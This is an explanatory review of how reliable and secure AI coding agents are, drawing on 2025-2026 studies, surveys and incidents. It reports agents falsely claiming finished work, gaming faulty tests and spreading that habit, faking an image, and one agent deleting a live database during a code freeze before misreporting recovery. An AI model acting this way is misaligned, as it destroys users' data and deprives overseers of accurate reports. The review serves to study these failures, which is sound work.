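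One mistake can also cause the next, as when an agent misunderstands the discount rules and then writes tests that confirm the misunderstanding. This does not necessarily change the 67 percent. If 98 percent is the chance of getting a decision right when all the earlier ones were right, the multiplication is valid even though the decisions are not independent. In that case, errors caused by earlier errors make failed tasks worse but not more common.

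Decisions also vary in difficulty. If 19 of 20 decisions are each right 99.5 percent of the time and the last, about combining discounts, is right only 70 percent of the time, the average is still 98 percent and the chance that all are right is 64 percent. Most of the risk then comes from the discount decision, and a reviewer who knows this can remove most of it. Agents that run tests and fix failures will do better than any of these figures, but only on mistakes that a test can detect.

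### Claims that the work is finished

After a long task, the developer may read the agent's closing report and little else. Yang and colleagues compared 435 such reports with the logs of what the agents had done. In 37 percent, at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 37 percent may include reports with no false claims. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations with coding agents. When Tang and colleagues used it, its sessions dated from January to April 2026 and nearly all involved Claude models, so the figure may not hold for newer models or other companies' agents.

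Agents often cite real evidence that supports a different claim from the one they make. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to a different branch from the pull request's, so the pull request had not changed. In another, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy program was the old version. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Sorting out a challenged claim took a median of 5.6 minutes of agent time, but more than 32 minutes in a tenth of cases, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

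Agents also leave things out of their reports. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. Readers who had only the agents' messages could answer 52 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 93 percent for readers who had the full record. When asked, the agents answered 94 percent correctly. A developer can therefore learn a lot by asking the agent what failed and what it did not test.

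An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the record did not support nine of the agents' reports, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in Yang and colleagues' data.

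An agent can also pass a test without meeting the requirement behind it. The discount function could pass the first test by returning £80 whenever the price is £100 and the code is SPRING20, but it would fail on every other price. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade them to game the test, but they could report the fault.

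When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent gamed the test. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent did so after seeing a teammate's gamed solution marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 gamed solutions, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also gamed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, and in one experiment a second warning nearly ended the behaviour.

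These rates are a poor guide to how often agents game tests in ordinary work, because every problem contained a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first gamed solution in most of the experiments. The behaviour also varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a gamed solution that had been accepted. A team that runs several agents on the same code would do better to remove a gamed solution from the shared record than to mark it as rejected, which leaves it there for other agents to copy.

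### What users of agents reported in 2026

Professionals' own accounts largely match the logs. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who were using coding agents in August and September. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, mostly because people recruited through social media had finished in under 13 minutes a survey designed to take 20 to 30. Of those who remained, half used agents every day, 53 percent worked as software developers or engineers, and 64 percent lived in the United States.

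Forty-one percent of respondents said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The same share often met over-engineering, meaning solutions more elaborate than the task needed, and 39 percent often met output that was plausible but incorrect. The most common reason for interrupting an agent, given by 65 percent, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half had interrupted one because it changed more than they had asked for. Sessions also became too long or confused, and 37 percent often restarted them for that reason.

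Respondents decided for themselves what "often" meant. The sample does not represent developers in general, and it leaves out everyone who had given up on agents, who might well have reported more problems. The 41 percent is also a share of people, whereas Yang and colleagues' 37 percent is a share of reports. Both studies still suggest that false claims of completion are common. Despite these problems, 76 percent of respondents thought agents were worth their cost.

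In *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (October 2026) analysed 14,714 posts on Cursor's public forum from August 2023 to November 2025. Context, including how Cursor finds the relevant project files, was the most common topic of both positive posts (406) and negative posts (667). This fits the idea that the same model gives good or bad results depending on the context it receives. Of the 395 posts about agents that got stuck in loops, broke working code or ignored instructions, 81 percent were negative.

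Forums attract people with something to fix, so these percentages do not measure how satisfied users were overall. Xue and colleagues also used a language model to judge the tone of each post, and it agreed with human checkers 81 percent of the time. Among negative posts, readers' attention moved from installation and access early on to the product's capabilities, and by late 2025 to pricing and dependability. This shift is weak evidence that the code had improved, because a price rise can draw attention away from remaining bugs.

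### Have better models removed the complaint?

The models improved greatly during 2026. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including web applications, 3D modelling and video, and the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for its predecessor and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

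Most of these projects are not programming, and some of the gain probably came from a second agent, which the testers had added by July 2026 to check the work and send it back for correction. But coding results also show a gain. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test for coding agents, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and its predecessor 32.4. The engineers who write the newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra before its release on every practical task they could think of, and counted it among a new class of models that they consider fully capable AI engineers.

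Errors have declined in ordinary work too. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, as did the share of those objections that concerned faulty code. Some of the overall decline in objections may reflect a shift from agents inside code editors to command-line agents, whose sessions had fewer objections per message throughout the period.

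The remaining errors are harder to see, partly because the tools remove the obvious ones first. Suppose that 100 changes from an older tool include 20 that crash and 10 that run but contain errors nobody will notice without looking. A newer agent runs its code and repairs the crashes, leaving one crash and eight hidden errors. The total falls from 30 to 9, but the hidden share rises from a third to nearly nine-tenths. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents already found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Wu and colleagues also cite an old observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that people get less practice at catching a system's failures as the failures become rarer.

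There is less direct evidence that errors have become harder to see. In Tang and colleagues' data, inaccurate reports by agents grew as a share of all problems, but the growth was not statistically significant within either type of tool. When the Remote Labor Index team tried replacing human judges with AI ones, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, 新智元 reports. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image of its model, and only opening the model itself revealed this.

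Figures on guessing are also mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions from many fields and subtracts points for wrong answers, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by answering wrongly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly.

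Models that know more have not always guessed less when they don't know the answer. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, had guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. A few weeks earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on 4 percent. A model that answers 67 percent of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives a wrong answer to about one question in six. The test measures what a model can recall without looking anything up, so it applies more to a chat assistant explaining an unfamiliar library than to an agent that can read the library's documentation and run the code.

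The newest models still fall short on complete pieces of work. Fable 5.2 fails on more than half of the Remote Labor Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave some of its own staff's tasks to six models, including those two, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Wu and colleagues' survey ended two months before Fable 5.2 came out, but its respondents were describing agents far better than those of 2025, and about two in five still often received work that was wrong or unfinished.

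## Insecure code, leaked data and agents with too much access

Survey answers about security are hard to interpret because a developer who worries about the security of AI coding tools may have any of three problems in mind. The generated code might contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Confidential information might reach the company that runs the model. An agent with access to live systems might damage them.

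| Risk | Example at the online shop | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in generated code | Any customer can create a discount code | Tests and reviews that look for misuse |
| Confidential data sent to a provider | A developer pastes customers' orders into a chat to track down a bug | Removing the data first, a strict contract, or a model on the shop's own computers |
| Damage by an agent | An agent clears out old test orders and deletes the real ones too | A separate test system, narrow permissions and backups |

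Fixing one of these risks may not reduce the others. Even if a model never wrote insecure code, using it would still send the shop's code to the model's provider. Running the model on the shop's own computers would prevent that, but the model could still delete the orders.

### Why working code can be insecure

Suppose the shop's marketing team wants a page for creating discount codes. An agent builds the page, adds a link to the staff menu and writes the function that saves each new code. It also writes tests that log in as a member of staff, create a code for 15 percent off and use it at the checkout. The tests all pass, but the function never checks who sent the request. Anyone who sends the server the same request as the staff page can create a code for 100 percent off, even though customers cannot see the link.

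Functional tests check that a program does what its users need, but a secure program must also block actions that users aren't allowed to take, which developers seldom mention in their prompts. For example, a test could log in as a customer, try to create a discount code and check that the program refuses. This test is easy to write, but ordinary use won't prompt anyone to write it. Honest customers will eventually find a bug that lets them combine two codes, but they would never forge a staff request to create one. An attacker would, so a flaw that normal users never trigger can still be easy to exploit.

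*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent based on the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports data from uploaded files. The agent wrote 207 lines, tested them and fixed a bug involving damaged files. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. The file format lets a file specify which kinds of object the program should create, and the agent's code accepted any kind, including dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a stricter reader for the same files and passed all the tests.

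### What security tests have found

The first systematic test of the security of Copilot's code came two months after GitHub previewed the tool. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) had Copilot complete 89 scenarios in which the obvious next lines of code could introduce a well-known weakness. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The rate across all of Copilot's output would have been lower, because the scenarios were chosen for their risk. Pearce and colleagues point out that the most likely continuation of a piece of code is not necessarily the best one. Much public code is insecure, so the most likely continuation can be too.

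A newer version of Copilot later did somewhat better on the same kind of task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54 to 27.25 percent. Researchers also began to write their prompts the way developers do. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (May 2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal gave seven AI tools the same 81 requests for Python code. The requests came from a public collection that restates many of Pearce and colleagues' scenarios in plain English. They describe a feature, such as storing an uploaded image in a database, without naming the flaw that a careless implementation would contain.

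The seven tools produced 567 pieces of code with 995 vulnerabilities, 65 percent of them rated high severity and 33 percent critical. Amazon's CodeWhisperer did best, with at least one vulnerability in 73 percent of its answers, compared with 85 to 90 percent for the other six tools. When asked for code to check whether a web address responds, IBM's watsonx wrote seven lines that an attacker could use to run commands on the server, while CodeWhisperer wrote 43 lines that checked the input first. When the researchers told watsonx to "validate and sanitize the input", it produced a 36-line version comparable to CodeWhisperer's. Some tools had labelled their own code as insecure in a comment.

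The researchers rated severity by type of flaw, so every flaw of a given type gets the same rating however much damage it could do in a particular program. About a quarter of all the flaws come from answers that left on a debugging mode, which developers should switch off before release. The researchers' scanner could not find six of the twelve types of flaw, so they used GPT-4o, one of the tools under test, to find those. The paper dates from 2026, but the models are from around 2024.

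Ordinary AI-generated code looks much safer. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined files on public GitHub attributed to AI and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9 percent of the generated code. Vulnerabilities were more common in Python files (16 to 18.5 percent) than in TypeScript files (2.5 to 7 percent). Most code never handles a password or an uploaded file, which probably explains much of the difference from Morkonda and colleagues' result. But automated scanners mainly look for known dangerous patterns, so they might not catch a missing check on who may create a discount code.

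Recent benchmarks give agents larger tasks and test security by attacking the finished program instead of scanning its source code. According to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70 percent of the working code that agents wrote had exploitable vulnerabilities. Wu, Ge and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The agents had to fill in missing functions, write whole files or rebuild a large part of a program from instructions that didn't mention security. The six agents produced working code in 74 to 91 percent of tasks, but even the best, based on Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1 percent.

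The agents did best on flaws that careful programming prevents. They avoided memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved space, in 34 percent of attempts. They did much worse when security depended on a rule that nobody had stated. Across all six models, only 18 percent of attempts at access-control tasks produced code that worked and was secure. For tasks that required withholding sensitive information, fewer than 1 percent did. The discount page needs such an unstated rule, because nothing in the code shows that only marketing staff may create discount codes.

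Asking for secure code helps. When the researchers added one sentence requesting it, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's results that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, with almost no loss of function. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The sentence did little to prevent flaws that expose information, since a general request for security does not specify which information is sensitive. For the shop, a specific instruction that only marketing staff may create codes would probably do more. Training can also help. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents completed more tasks securely after training that taught them to plan and test for unstated security needs.

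### Is generated code less secure than human code?

None of these benchmarks shows whether a person would have done better. Morkonda and colleagues did not test any people. Wu, Ge and colleagues chose only tasks in which the original code contained a vulnerability, so that code would have scored zero on every task. Their security experts also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

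A fair comparison would give professionals the same task and information and randomly assign who may use AI. Both groups would finish the work as they normally do, including review. Security testers would then attack the code without knowing which group had written it. No study here meets all of these conditions, but several meet some.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early experiment, found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The 47 participants included students, and the assistant used an early OpenAI model. Other early experiments had results more favourable to AI. In one with 58 students, the group with AI produced at most 10 percent more critical security bugs, and another with 25 people found that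 Copilot improved security on the harder problem.

Two later experiments with more experienced participants found no significant difference. In Jost, Horstmann and colleagues' *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 159 people, most of them freelance or industry developers, built a small web application with user accounts. Each participant used either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 people who did not keep to their assigned tools, which makes the groups less comparable.

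In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one task with Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection and read a Gmail account with its owner's permission. Copilot helped participants write working code but did not significantly improve the code's security. Only two participants explicitly mentioned security in their prompts, although the researchers had told everyone they would assess security. Many participants did not realise their finished code was insecure.

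The largest comparison used no participants. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions that people had written and had three models write each one again from its name, inputs and description. A scanner then looked for vulnerabilities in every version. It flagged these shares of the functions:

| Language | People | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
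|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java. In C the shares were closer, and people's code had the most high-severity findings: 13,565, compared with 5,941 for the OpenAI model. (Qwen's low figure in C is partly misleading, because 16 percent of its functions were empty or malformed and the scanner could not examine them.)

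The advantage in C depends on whether findings are counted per function or per line. The human functions averaged 26 lines and the OpenAI model's 15, so the human code had roughly 1.8 high-severity findings per thousand lines and the model's 1.5. By the same calculation, Qwen's rate was about 1.9 and DeepSeek's 5.8. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' functions are shorter because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. If so, counting per function favors the models. Counting per line is also flawed, because adding harmless lines would make any function look safer. The human functions also came from published projects, where other people may have corrected them, while the models wrote first drafts without seeing the rest of the program.

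The models in that study are old. For example, the OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the scanner flagged about a third of its answers. They chose those tasks because they tend to produce flaws, so this rate is not comparable with those in the table.

Together, these studies do not support a general claim that generated code is less secure than human code on the same task. The evidence that it is less secure is strongest for older models writing Python and Java, and the experiments provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026. Even if generated code had the same number of flaws per line as human code, a company would ship twice as many flaws if AI doubled the amount of code it shipped.

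Counts of flaws in real projects also can't show whether AI code is safer than human code unless they account for how much of the code each wrote. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75 percent of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people. If people had also written 90 percent of the code, for example, AI would have introduced up to 25 percent of the vulnerabilities with 10 percent of the code.

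### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that other people publish in online registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A developer installs a package by typing a command with its name. Models sometimes invent package names, and the command then usually fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. This allows an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and waits for a developer to install it.

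In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, the average was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. The best models had therefore barely improved, although the one open model in the new test had caught up with the commercial ones. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one could reach customers of several AI companies at once.

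Attacks seem to be rare so far. About six months later, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of the names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

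Checking that a package exists is not enough protection, because an attacker can publish one under the name a model wrongly suggests. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the names they wrongly suggested already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages. A developer should also check who publishes the package and whether established projects use it. Churilov did not test agents that can search a package registry, and such agents might avoid many of these mistakes. But when an agent installs packages without asking, a person loses a chance to notice an odd name.

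### What leaves the developer's machine

Most AI coding tools run their models on the provider's computers, so anything the model reads must be sent there. Pearce and colleagues described how Copilot in 2021 periodically uploaded some of the surrounding lines, the cursor's position and other technical details as the developer typed. GitHub did not say how Copilot chose the lines. Developers decide what to paste into a chat assistant, but an agent also uploads the files it opens and the output of its commands. A password in a settings file or a customer's address in an error log can therefore reach the provider without anyone deciding to send it.

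For *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 19 software practitioners about such risks. One feared that a tool might read the passwords and keys stored alongside the company's code. Another worried that a trading strategy could end up in a model's training data, where a stranger might retrieve it with the right prompt. A third handled government data and said that putting it online could break the law. None of the three was reporting an actual leak. Most interviewees thought the risks were manageable, and one said people treated the tools as toys and rarely considered where their input went.

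In contracts with business customers, providers usually promise not to train their models on the customers' code or prompts. Many contracts also limit how long the provider keeps the data. Some of Pan and colleagues' interviewees and one developer in Google's interviews doubted such promises because customers cannot check them. Others trusted them, and one preferred tools from large companies, expecting better protection.

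A provider's promise not to train on user data covers only part of the risk, even if the provider keeps it in full. It would prevent the trading strategy from appearing in someone else's chat, but it wouldn't stop thieves who break into the provider's systems. Protection against theft depends more on how much data the provider stores and for how long. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers feared both theft and leaks through training, so they avoided entering real code.

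Pan and colleagues' interviewees took similar precautions. Some replaced real names and numbers with placeholders such as "ABCD", or asked general questions instead of pasting in their code. Others used offline tools for sensitive work, and some employers restricted which tools employees could use. But a model that sees less of the program has less information to work with, and one senior engineer said the company's internal assistant was less accurate than outside tools because it had learned from less data.

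Even with a safe provider, the finished product can still leak its users' data. Horstmann and colleagues asked 30 developers to find the privacy problems in the plan for a fitness app, first on their own and then with web searches and ChatGPT. The participants found ChatGPT's answers clear, but the advice was often generic and missed problems specific to the app.

### An agent that deleted a live database

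A coding agent can change anything its permissions allow. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a browser-based coding service, and posting about the work on X. During a code freeze, when the agent had instructions to change nothing, it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it using the restore function.

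Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X, writing that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating each app's development database from its live one, and started work on a mode that would let users plan changes with the agent without allowing it to edit the code.

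The separation is the more important change. An instruction in a prompt makes an action less likely but does not prevent it, and violations of explicit instructions were the most common complaint in Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete live data, any delete command it generates will fail. The agent in Lemkin's case also generated an explanation that it had panicked, but this was more generated text and is poor evidence of what went wrong.

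The incident shows that a company can't rely on the agent to report the extent of the damage correctly, although one case can't show how often agents do such damage. People therefore need to know how to restore a backup themselves, and the agent should not have permission to delete it. Narrow permissions also help protect against outsiders, who may hide malicious instructions in files that an agent reads.

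### AI as a defender

AI tools also find and repair vulnerabilities. Morkonda and colleagues note that models can often identify flaws in code they have just written, and ask why the tools don't check it before handing it over. A second model can help because different models make different mistakes. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' test, at least one of the six agents produced working, secure code for 44 percent of the tasks, compared with 25 percent for the best agent alone. This shows that using more than one model could improve results, but not that a reviewing model would recognise the secure version.

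Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing. It proves that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, not only for those somebody chose to test. Another program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after first repairing bugs it had found in some of them. Such proofs used to take experts years. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

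A proof covers only the property someone has stated. One of Anthropic's examples proves that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The shop's discount page could have a proof like that and still let any customer create a discount code. To prove that the page prevents this, someone would first have to specify who may create codes, which the original request left out.

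Fixing security flaws takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports on a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the list marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had gone to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm that each flaw is real, repair it without breaking anything else and release a new version. AI can draft the repair, but someone still has to check it, and users remain exposed until they install the update.

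## Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output with less checking than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a developer may need only a glance to approve a new button colour, but a glance would almost certainly be too little for code that issues refunds.

Over-reliance differs from frequent use. A developer who works with an agent all day and tests everything it produces may rely on it to the right degree, while one who pastes a single unread answer into a live system each month relies on it too much. Trust is an attitude, and people can act against it, for example by merging code they distrust because a release is due, so Yang and colleagues cite a warning against treating acceptance of a tool's work as a measure of trust. Dependence means being unable to do the work without the tool, which causes trouble when the service goes down, even for developers who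 check its output carefully.

### When a check pays

Suppose a check takes time *C* and catches a share *d* of errors. The code contains an error with probability *p*, and an error that gets through costs *L* more than one caught now. The check saves *d* × *p* × *L* on average, so it pays when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *C*, or equally when *p* > *C* / (*d* × *L*).

Take a ten-minute check that catches 80 percent of errors. If a missed error costs eight hours, or 480 minutes, the threshold is 10 / (0.8 × 480), about 2.6 percent. If it costs 15 minutes, the threshold is 10 / (0.8 × 15), about 83 percent. A weaker check needs a much higher error rate to be worth the same ten minutes:

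| Cost of a missed error | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Pays if *p* is above 83% | Never pays |
| 2 hours | 10% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 2.6% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. For example, spending 10 minutes checking a throwaway script isn't worthwhile if repairing it would take 15 minutes, unless the tool is usually wrong.

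People seldom know an agent's error rate, which changes with the task and with every new model. A good track record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that gets one task in 20 wrong still has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 in a row correctly. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 2.6 percent, a developer would need about 114 correct results in a row on similar tasks, all properly checked. A developer who has stopped checking sees only the obvious failures, so the agent's record looks better than it is. People also tend to overestimate what language models know, according to research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

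The person who would spend *C* on the check is often not the one who would bear *L*. Skipping the check may suit the developer but be a bad decision for the shop if a colleague has to repair the checkout at night.

### Why people check too little

Generated code tends to look tidy whether or not it works, so reviewers who treat messy code as a sign of carelessness get no such warning. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), and 61 percent agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". Asking the tool to explain its code may not help. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Yang and colleagues mention a participant in another study who relied on a code comment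 that described something the code did not do.

Developers also check less when the tool keeps succeeding, because a check that finds nothing feels like wasted time, and time is harder to spare when a release is due in an hour. Half of the agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents tended to agree more strongly if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, found it demanding to handle approval requests and other interruptions, or felt pressure to keep up with others. These correlations are weak (0.21 to 0.24), and a single survey cannot establish which came first.

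After an agent has asked permission for dozens of harmless commands, a developer may approve a dangerous one out of habit. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

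Wu and colleagues found that respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these people may watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary instead of reviewing each request. The researchers acknowledge that quick approval can also be sensible for familiar or low-risk actions.

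Respondents generally did not report closer review when the stakes were higher. Those who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. How much autonomy developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the type of activity. Differences between developers accounted for 28 percent of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for 2 percent. The remaining 70 percent was unexplained and may partly reflect developers adjusting autonomy to particular tasks.

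It might help if agents asked developers for input less often and at better-chosen moments. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, whose most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers then built Hedwig, an agent that adjusts how often it asks based on the developer's past approvals and rejections. In a small test with a simulated cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed approval and two that did not. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. With a simulated permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

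If a developer approves every change without reading it, a system like Hedwig could wrongly learn to ask for approval less often. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may limit this problem.

Checking more is one of several ways to reduce the risk. Wu and colleagues asked what would make people give agents more autonomy and analysed 175 answers. Two-thirds wanted the agent to be more reliable, which lowers *p*. About a third wanted to see what it was doing and why, which makes checks easier and more effective. A third wanted firm limits on what it could do, and 19 percent wanted to be able to contain or undo mistakes. Limits and containment both lower *L*.

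### What developers check before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) gives the fullest account of how professionals supervise agents. The researchers interviewed 17 developers who used agents for professional work at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the answers describe older agents in companies that could afford to use them freely.

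Much of the supervision happened before the agent wrote any code. Some developers listed things it must never delete or maintained a file of instructions about the project, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent, questioned its choices, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One wrote the central piece of code by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem.

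The developers rarely watched a run in progress, and most never set out to read the agent's record of its reasoning. Their tasks were small and finished quickly, so there was little to watch. An unusually long run or conversation could alert them to a problem. One developer had found that giving a confused agent the right information did not help it recover, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

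Most of the checking that the software professionals described came after the agent had changed the code. They read the changes file by file, ran tests, tried the program by hand or had another model assess the result. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might also have changed other parts of the code.

The professionals checked AI output less strictly for prototypes and other new programs that no existing system depended on. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. For changes to established software, one approved every line, and another sometimes reviewed the code more strictly than if a person had written it. This largely follows the checking rule, since a broken demonstration does little harm, although the harm grows if the company later turns it into a product.

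Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing finished work, and regard them as necessary adaptations to the amount of material, not as laziness:

- Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. But agents often ignore instructions, as Tang and colleagues found, so a good plan is weak evidence of good code.
- Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is only as safe as the tests are complete.
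- Others skimmed the changes, the agent's summary or the names of its functions. Skimming can reveal a missing file, but it would probably not reveal that customers can combine two discount codes.
- In unfamiliar areas, developers tended simply to trust the agent. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

Agreement between agents is some evidence, but models share mistakes, such as the invented package names in Churilov's test.

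### Surveys on unverified code

Most figures on unchecked code come from companies that sell ways to check it. In October 2025, Sonar asked developers how much they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (recording the change in the repository's history). Forty-eight percent completely agreed, and Sonar reports this as the share who always check. Another 27 percent somewhat agreed and 14 percent disagreed. Automated tests and a reviewer may still check the code after a developer commits it, so this result does not mean that half of developers send unchecked code to customers.

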